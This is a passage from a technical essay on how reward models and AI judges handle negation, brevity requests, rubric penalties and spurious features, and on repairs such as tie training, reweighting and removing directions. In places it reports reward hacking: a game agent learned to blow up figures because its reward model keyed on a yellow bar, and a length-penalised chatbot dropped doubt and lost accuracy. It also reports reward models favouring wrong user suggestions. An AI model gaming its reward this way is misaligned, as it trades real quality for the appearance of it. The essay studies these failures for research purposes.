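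A search for slightly longer answers found a similar imbalance in one small reward model. The highest-scoring three-token answer scored 9.4 for "greatest" and 4.6 for "worst". Scores for different questions aren't directly comparable, but their ranges are. The lowest scores were −12.6 and −12.5, so the range was about 22 points for "greatest" and 17 for "worst". When the search was run without the one-word limit, the highest-scoring answers it found for "worst" didn't name anything and stressed that the question was a matter of opinion.

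### Asking a judge for the worse answer

A standard reward model produces a score, so a developer who wants the worse of two responses takes the lower-scoring one. An AI judge that reads instructions can be asked directly which response is worse. *GRP* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2025) asked three judges either which of two answers was better or which was worse, changing only the question and the verdict labels. The 350 pairs of answers came from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively right.

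| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |

All three models, which date from 2024, did better with the reversed question. They also improved by 4 to 5 points when the question was reversed in a minimal prompt, with no grading procedure or instruction to think step by step, so the gain didn't depend on elaborate instructions. Newer judges may not show the same gain.

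Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and had to be right both times to score. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first answer would score zero. The improvement may therefore come partly from more consistent verdicts, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from better judgement. Gemini's gain is also only eight pairs.

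They suggest that ruling out an answer is easier because one clear mistake is enough. This fits the large gains in mathematics, where Claude went from 60.7% to 76.8%. They also suggest that stronger judges benefit more. That pattern disappeared when Claude wrote the answers. GPT-4o then gained 0.7 points, Claude 1.9, and Gemini 6.0.

These results are good evidence that the negative version of a question isn't always harder for a judge. However, "worse" is an ordinary comparative, and a judge can apply it without processing "not". Hasan and colleagues' results for "incorrect" and "not correct" show how much the difference between a negative word and "not" can matter. The number of candidates may matter too. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) studies conflicts between a model's answers to "Which are correct?" and "Which are incorrect?" Identifying the worse of two answers also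 identifies the better one, but with a longer list a model has to judge every candidate, and its two selections can overlap or leave some candidates out.

### Requests for a shorter answer

A request for brevity is a harder test for a reward model because the request often conflicts with the general preference for longer responses that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes.

Suppose a reward model adds a bonus of 0.2 points for each unit of length. A request for detail raises the bonus to 0.35, and a request for brevity lowers it to 0.05. The table compares two equally good answers, one three units longer than the other.

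| Request | Longer answer's lead | Predicted chance that a person prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about length | 0.60 | 65% |
| "Give a detailed answer" | 1.05 | 74% |
| "Give a brief answer" | 0.15 | 54% |

Both requests move the score difference by 0.45 points in the right direction, but the model gets every pair with a request for detail right and every pair with a request for brevity wrong. A model that ignored both requests would have the same accuracy. Like "not" in Zhou and colleagues' prompts, the request for brevity can shift the scores in the right direction but by too little to change the outcome.

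A fair test would use the same long and short answers with three prompts: one with no length instruction, one asking for a longer answer and one asking for a shorter one. It should measure how much each instruction changes the difference between the two scores, as well as which answer scores higher. The answers should be equally good apart from length, because a short answer that leaves out something essential can deserve a lower score even when the user wants brevity.

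*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the general preference for longer answers and the failure to follow length instructions as related problems. It reports that language models trained on human preferences often struggle to follow explicit length instructions. This evidence concerns the language models themselves, which can write too much even if their reward models score brevity correctly, for example because they can't judge the length of an answer while writing it.

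The prompts in the training data may also favour one direction. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that users sometimes ask for longer and more detailed answers. If these requests are more common than requests for brevity, a model gets more practice with them, and a model that ignores instructions will learn that longer answers are better on average. A fixed length penalty would not solve this, because it would also penalise detail that users asked for. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* similarly reports that earlier corrections for length made reward models less accurate because they ignored cases where length legitimately affects people's preferences.

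A judge also has to recognise when an answer is too long. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash assess the length of 100 synthetic chatbot answers. It identified 70% of those labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too verbose. The second figure is based on at most about 22 answers, because the judge made only 19 mistakes about length in total.

Another study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), found that AI judges agreed with human labels much better on verbosity than on other qualities. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity and at most 0.33 for the other qualities. For verbosity, they assessed how much detail an answer contained compared with what the prompt asked for. Judges may measure detail fairly well but tend not to call it excessive. This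 is only a guess, because the two studies used different judges and data, but it would fit the earlier distinction between detecting a feature and giving it the right sign.

### Rubrics that add and subtract points

A rubric divides the overall judgement into separate criteria, each with its own weight. Developers use rubrics to test models and increasingly to produce rewards for training. A positive weight adds points when a response meets the criterion, and a negative weight subtracts them. In the Autorubric software, the score for criteria with yes-or-no verdicts is

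score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. If all the weights are negative, the score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the penalties.

A rubric can discourage something by rewarding its absence or penalizing its presence. Suppose a doctor wants a response to identify a viral infection and not recommend antibiotics. Two versions of the rubric both give 6 points for the diagnosis. The first also gives 4 points for "does not recommend antibiotics", while the second takes away 4 points for "recommends antibiotics".

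| Response | Absence earns 4 points | Presence costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, no antibiotics | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis and antibiotics | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Antibiotics, no diagnosis | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first version gives an empty response 40% of the maximum score, because an empty response doesn't recommend antibiotics. The second version gives it zero, but also raises the score of a harmful response that recommends the wrong drug from −0.67 to zero. Training a chatbot on the second version therefore wouldn't favor saying nothing over giving bad advice. A rubric made up only of penalties would give the empty response a perfect score, which is the same problem as with Cheng's list of prohibitions.

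The wording also determines which mistakes a judge is likely to make. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI judges agreed with human experts on 89–98% of the criteria that the experts considered unmet, but were stricter than the experts about counting a criterion as met. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of unmet criteria and 70% of met ones. If the rubric penalises a response that "recommends antibiotics", the judge misses 30% of the responses that recommend them and wrongly penalises 5% of the others. If it instead rewards a response that "does not recommend antibiotics", the judge wrongly rewards 5% of the responses that recommend them and withholds points from 30% of those that don't.

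On average, the judge shrinks the gap between good and bad responses to 65% of its proper size in both versions, so a strict judge doesn't automatically make penalties less reliable than rewards. This calculation assumes that the judge handles "recommends" and "does not recommend" equally well, which the negation results give some reason to doubt. Another reason for caution is that the judges tested by Fox and colleagues were much worse at noticing missing content than added content.

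Published accuracy figures don't show whether judges are less accurate on criteria that subtract points, because each figure combines many criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, includes a set of criteria that physicians also judged. Researchers usually report agreement as macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and has a maximum of 1. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports 0.72–0.76 on its own rubrics and cites 0.709 for HealthBench. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, got between 0.619 and 0.689 on HealthBench with a panel of five recent judges, depending on the wording.

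In Han and Kim's experiment, the official grading prompt scored about 0.06 below the original criteria, even though it asks for an explanation first. A difference in wording could therefore easily hide a difference between positive and negative criteria, or be mistaken for one. In a better test, the same judge would grade the same responses under the same prompt, with each criterion written both as a reward for an absence and as a penalty for a presence.

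Some criteria are ambiguous when the thing they refer to is missing. In Rao and Callison-Burch's dialogues, each reply was supposed to make good use of a given fact, but three of the contexts contained a placeholder instead of a fact. People marked the criterion as met for all 18 replies in those contexts, while a judge called Jev marked it as unmet for 16. In one case where all the judges disagreed with the people, Gemini explained that the reply couldn't use a fact that wasn't there. That reading is sensible, so the disagreement shows a gap in the rubric rather than a failure to notice the missing fact.

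A criterion about whether a chatbot recovered from its errors caused similar trouble when the chatbot had made none. Jev chose "not applicable" for 17 of 25 dialogues and "No" for the other eight, and all eight "No" answers disagreed with the human label. The label excluded "not applicable" answers, most of which came from people who had seen no error, so it probably reflects mainly the people who did see one.

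### From "errors throughout" to "few or no errors"

The grammar scale in the same study is a natural example of "less is better", because essays with less frequent errors get a higher level. From lowest to highest, the levels describe errors "throughout", "many" errors, "some" errors, "minimal" errors and "few or no errors". Rao and Callison-Burch had AI judges apply this scale to 258 essays by school students learning English. Two trained people had rated each essay.

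Two of the five judges were versions of Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. One version chose a level and the other calculated an average level. The other three judges were language models. The table compares grammar with cohesion, whose descriptions mention things a reader can look for, such as transitional words. The human figures show how often one person's rating matched the other's.

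| Judge | Cohesion, exact level right | Grammar, exact level right | Grammar, average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, chosen level | 39.1% | 0.4% | −1.77 |
| Jev, average level | 40.7% | 3.9% | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.6% | 1.6% | −1.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.9% | 19.0% | −0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 3.5% | −1.59 |
| Human raters | 45.3% | 50.4% | – |

All five judges were less accurate on grammar than on the other five traits. Picking a level at random would be right 20% of the time, so most of them were making a systematic mistake. The last column shows that they rated the essays too low. Luna put 192 of the 258 essays at the bottom level, while the human raters used that level once in 516 ratings.

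The judges therefore got the direction right but applied too large a penalty. They tended to give higher levels to essays that people also rated higher, though the relationship was weaker than between two people. Reward models made the opposite error with jargon, which they penalised too little. Rao and Callison-Burch shifted each judge's ratings by whichever whole number of levels worked best for each trait. The judges' average accuracy then came within about a point of the human figure or exceeded it on all six traits. Choosing the shifts using the same essays slightly overstates the judges' accuracy, but the main problem was clearly where they placed the levels.

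The quantifiers "some" and "many" may have contributed, because they don't specify how many errors are normal for a student learning English. The human raters had learned this in training, but the judges had only the descriptions. Both scales also describe the top level as "native-like", which could make a judge too strict, but because the scales share this wording, it can't by itself explain why the judges did so much worse on grammar than on cohesion. The traits differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the quantifiers alone.

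Perplexity's Decider, another model given the same descriptions, matched the human-assigned level on 47.1% or 51.0% of ratings across all six traits, depending on how it gave its answer, compared with 51.4% for humans. Grammar wasn't its worst trait when it chose a level directly. A model can therefore apply this scale reasonably well without example essays, although it's unclear why Decider succeeded where the others failed.

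The judges were also strict about the absence of errors in a test of factual accuracy, where they applied the standard for the top level, "entirely accurate", more literally than people did. People gave that level to 50 of 120 answers, while Jev gave it to 12 of the 118 it rated. In two cases where none of the five judges gave the top level, the language models pointed to a specific false claim, such as that an SD card needs no power supply.

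Researchers could test whether vague quantifiers cause the trouble with grammar by replacing them with approximate error rates, such as one error in every ten sentences. A matched scale would count correct sentences, so that nine correct sentences in ten earned the same level. If a judge placed essays correctly on the second scale but too low on the first, the negative wording would be responsible. If it did equally well on both, the vague quantifiers would be the more likely cause.

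## Ways to teach a reward model that less is better

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every technical term, and its developers want it to subtract points instead. Most of the repairs researchers have proposed would weaken this reward, but fewer would turn it into a penalty. Whether a repair produces a penalty depends largely on which examples the developers add and how people label them.

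### Where different labels leave the weight

Take two responses that differ only in jargon, one with Δ more technical terms than the other. If the model's weight on jargon is w, their scores differ by wΔ. If people choose the jargon-heavy response in a share q of such pairs, the average gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to w is

(sigmoid(wΔ) − q)·Δ

The weight stops changing when sigmoid(wΔ) equals q, where the model's predicted preference matches the labels. In the table, the weight starts at +0.5, with Δ = 1 and a step size of 0.1.

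| Labels on the pairs | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain response always wins | −2.1 | −4.6 | none, keeps falling |
| Plain response wins 79.1% of the time | −1.1 | −1.3 | −1.33 |
| Each response wins half the time (a tie) | +0.04 | 0.00 | 0 |

The middle row uses the human choices from Bharadwaj and colleagues' jargon test, from which the model can learn both the direction of the penalty and how large it should be. When the plain response always wins, as in the first row, the gradient never reaches zero, so the penalty grows until the developers stop training or something else in the data counteracts it. The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added had this drawback because a rule always put the jargon in the rejected response.

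A tie moves the weight towards zero, whether the weight is positive or negative. This is right for a feature people don't care about, such as a hotel's street number. But if people dislike jargon, ties would shrink a correct penalty, taking its weight from −0.5 to −0.04 after 100 steps.

### Training on ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding ties to ordinary preference data. Each tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and one is randomly labeled as chosen. The training method doesn't change.

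They argue that ordinary training gives spurious features weight for two reasons. Chosen responses may contain more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with something people want. Collecting more pairs from the same source fixes neither problem. The two effects cancel if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model can measure everything people care about, but real reward models measure quality imperfectly, like the one in the earlier worked example about length.

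The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes an experiment in which a small neural network learned from artificial data where spurious features correlated with quality. The test data reversed that correlation. With ordinary training, test accuracy stayed at about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs.

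With ties, the network was still about 45 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they opposed it, down from about 70 points without ties.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and the size of its lobby didn't matter, but they correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. The table shows the model's accuracy on test data that kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

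| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in spurious details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so extra data can't explain the ten-point gap in the last column. The theory also predicts that contrast matters. For a linear model in a simple case, Moya and colleagues prove that ties shrink the spurious weights to at most

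αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of their original size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and σ² measure how much the spurious features vary in ordinary pairs and in ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and both kinds vary equally, up to 75% of the weight can remain. If the ties vary five times as much, at most 37.5% remains. Training only on ties would remove the spurious weights completely, but the model would learn nothing about what people want.

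Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a pool of ties with a model trained on ordinary pairs and keeps those where its scores for the two responses differ most. On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, where the number of emojis in a response was the spurious feature, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

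Training on some ties can make a reward model rely more on spurious features. Suppose a model adds 1 point for a long response and subtracts 0.5 for a list, and people care about neither. In a tie between a long list and a short paragraph, the model scores the list 0.5 points higher. Training reduces that gap by lowering both weights, which weakens the reward for length but strengthens the penalty on lists. If responses differ in list structure much more often than in length, the model may rely on spurious features more than it did before.

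Tie training also requires someone to decide that two responses are equally good. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* pointed out that developers can't observe true quality, only how good a response looks after a quick or careful inspection. According to the reply, ties can't take a model beyond the best available judge. They can still reduce its reliance on whatever impresses a hasty judge but not a careful one.

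Ties can teach "less is better" if the two responses differ in content quality as well as length. Suppose people would give up 0.4 units of content quality to avoid one unit of length. They would then be indifferent between a short answer and one that is a unit longer and 0.4 units better. A reward model that values content can score these answers equally only if its weight on length is negative. The ties must come from real judgements of indifference, because ties made by changing a response's length while preserving its content push the weight to zero.

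### Examples that separate a cue from its cause

An informal experiment with a simple computer game shows what can go wrong when developers add only bad examples. The player must help human figures get past obstacles and off the screen, and a yellow bar grows each time one escapes. The player can also blow a figure up, which is nearly always a mistake, so the game responds with a large yellow frowning face.

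The researcher trained a reward model to recognise when a figure escapes, but it mostly learned to recognise the growing bar. The frowning face covered the bar with yellow and received an even higher reward. A program trained on those rewards therefore learned to blow up the figures.

To correct this, the researcher took the frames with the highest rewards from that program's games, labelled them as unrewarded and trained the reward model again. A program trained on the new rewards saved almost everyone, so the repair seemed to have worked. A reader who reran the experiment tested the reward models on artificial frames in which the bar grew but nobody escaped, and on others in which a figure escaped but the bar stayed still.

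The bad examples hardly changed the score for the bar alone, which went from 0.578 to 0.597. An escape without the bar scored close to zero before and after. The pattern was the same with every number of bad examples up to 720. The model had learned to reject explosions but still relied on the bar to detect an escape. In frames from real games, the bar always grows when a figure escapes, so the added frames couldn't teach the model to recognise an escape without it.

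The reader then edited some frames of escapes so that the bar stayed still, and labelled them as rewarded. As few as 40 of these frames raised the score for escapes without the bar. They also cut the score for the bar alone from 0.516 to 0.191, although the reader hadn't labelled any frames of the bar alone as unrewarded.

This doesn't show that good examples generally work better than bad ones. Frames of the bar growing alone, labelled as unrewarded, would also have separated the two, but the reader didn't try them. For a reward model that favours jargon, the equivalent of the first repair would be to add rejected answers that are wrong and full of jargon. The model could fit those by penalising the errors while still rewarding jargon. It couldn't do this with a pair in which an expert answer in plain words is preferred to an equally expert one full of jargon.

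Robot reward models have few useful examples of failure because failures take time, can damage equipment and rarely appear in public datasets. *Position*, which found that these models raise their scores while a robot is failing, tested three ways of showing failures to a reward model based on GPT-5. The examples went into the prompt, so the model's weights didn't change.

Written descriptions of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not letting go, made little difference. Adding videos of failures improved agreement with human rankings by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it down. On the hardest tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard, the model also needed a score for each moment of the failed attempt, and the gain was then about 10%. The researchers had no human scores at that level of detail, so they sampled ten series of scores from the model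 and kept one that ranked the attempts as people had.

Artificial failures may not be enough to train a reward model. One of the three reward models in the study had learned from altered videos of successful attempts, and its score still rose while a robot spilled nuts beside a plate. The results support collecting real failures, although a stricter test would check whether the same number of successful videos helps less than real failures do.

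### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

Developers can also keep their existing pairs and change how much each one counts in training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to edit the chosen response in a pair, for example by removing formatting or wordiness while keeping the main content. If the edit changes the model's scores a lot, the model is probably relying on those surface features, so DynaCF gives the pair less weight in the next training step.

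If the chosen response leads by 2 points and the edit reduces its lead to 1.4, the pair counts 40% as much as usual. It counts even less if the edited response falls behind the rejected one, but never less than 10%. The edited responses are used only to measure the model's sensitivity, not as training examples.

On RM-Bench, a reward model test, the method helped most on hard questions, where surface features are a poor guide to quality. Accuracy on these rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. On easy questions it stayed around 90–91%. The smaller model still did no better than guessing on the hard questions, so it probably still relied heavily on surface features.

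When Liu and colleagues calculated each pair's sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on the hard questions fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned which surface features to rely on, so the sensitivities measured then are a poor guide to which pairs will cause problems later.

This method can shrink a reward for jargon but, at least in a simple case, can't turn it into a penalty. Suppose jargon is a model's only feature and the response with jargon wins 54.4% of the time, as in the training sample from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Ordinary training gives jargon a weight of about 0.18, and this method gives it about 0.09. As the weight approaches zero, removing jargon changes the score less, so every pair regains its full influence on training, and training raises the weight again.

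### Removing a feature after training

Fein and colleagues tried to correct trained reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's final internal states for wordy answers and for concise answers to the same questions, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for wordiness. They then removed the component along that direction from the internal state before the last layer calculated the score. Because this changes the state itself, it would affect both outputs of a judge that answers "Yes" or "No", unlike the one-sided correction of the skin-lesion classifier.

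Removing a direction makes its weight irrelevant, whether positive or negative, so the effect depends on the model's original bias. In an older model that rewarded length, the correction cut the correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067. In a newer model that penalised wordiness, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305.

The five reward models in this audit included some of the strongest available at the time. Several of the newer ones had learned "less is better" too strongly, and on maths questions they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the wordiness direction reduced this error without lowering accuracy on answers of normal length.

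All five models also preferred confident answers. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced this bias in every model. But confidence is sometimes useful information, so removing it can do harm. In a related test of whether models favoured high confidence only for answers they could judge correctly, the full correction raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another. A weaker correction avoided this drop.

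Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers took questions that each model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The rule "less agreement is better" is wrong here because the model has to penalise agreement only when the user is wrong, which a single weight on agreement can't do.

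### Corrections that create a new bias

A simpler correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its scores. One published method fits a curve of score against length across many questions, then subtracts the curve from the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that, on a set of everyday requests, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 in five models.

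That figure mixes answers to different questions. Among answers to the same question, all four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On maths questions, the method instead left all five models favouring longer answers, and in the four newer models this bias was also larger than the original one.

A small example shows how a correction can create a penalty. This model doesn't care about length, but hard questions happen to get longer answers and higher scores:

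| Question | Answer length | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 words | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Easy | 300 words | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 500 words | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 700 words | 4.0 | 1.2 |

Across all four answers, the score rises by 0.4 points per 100 words, so the correction subtracts that amount. This brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but the shorter answer to each question now scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one. Training compares a chatbot's answers with other answers to the same question, so this new penalty on longer answers would affect it, while the original difference between easy and hard questions would not.

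A length penalty can also shorten answers as intended but make a model more confident and less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama chatbot with a strong reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended factual questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty left both confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

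According to the paper, once extra words lowered the reward, the chatbot learned to raise it in other ways. Dropping expressions of doubt shortens answers and removes phrases that reward models tend to score lower. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that the chatbot needed to get the facts right. The results don't show which explanation is right, but in either case the length penalty made the chatbot worse.

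An ordinary test of the reward model could miss this damage. The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or lowers true quality, because the result also depends on which responses the chatbot later produces. Developers need to train a chatbot with the corrected model, or use the model to select a chatbot's best answers, and then measure quality and several possible biases. None of the 30 published works in the paper's survey reported all the evidence needed to establish success. Twelve found that the resulting answers improved in quality but didn't check for enough other biases.

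### Teaching a penalty or hiding a reward

The most direct way to teach a reward model that less jargon is better is to train it on pairs that differ only in jargon, labelled by people who compared them. These pairs can make the weight on jargon negative and also teach the model at what point less jargon stops being better. Ties between equally informative answers, the reweighting in *DynaCF* and removing a direction all move the model towards indifference. That is enough for lobby sizes, but an indifferent model would still fail to reflect the preference for less jargon that people expressed in 79% of the jargon pairs.

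Subtracting a length penalty from the score can make the total fall as an answer gets longer, but the network keeps its old associations. If it has learned to reward answers that look thorough, jargon and confident phrasing can still earn that reward with a smaller penalty than added length. Training the network directly on pairs of answers that differ in length could leave the same problem, so developers would have to check for it there too.

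Even the correct length penalty can make a reward model less accurate. In the earlier example with a true penalty of 0.4 points per unit of length, the model that could measure only length learned a weight of +0.2. Subtracting 0.6 points per unit would give it the correct weight of −0.4. It would no longer reward padding, but it would choose the better of two ordinary answers only 42% of the time, down from 58%, because length had been its only clue to quality. To learn that less is better without losing accuracy, a reward model also needs to get better at recognising what makes longer answers good.
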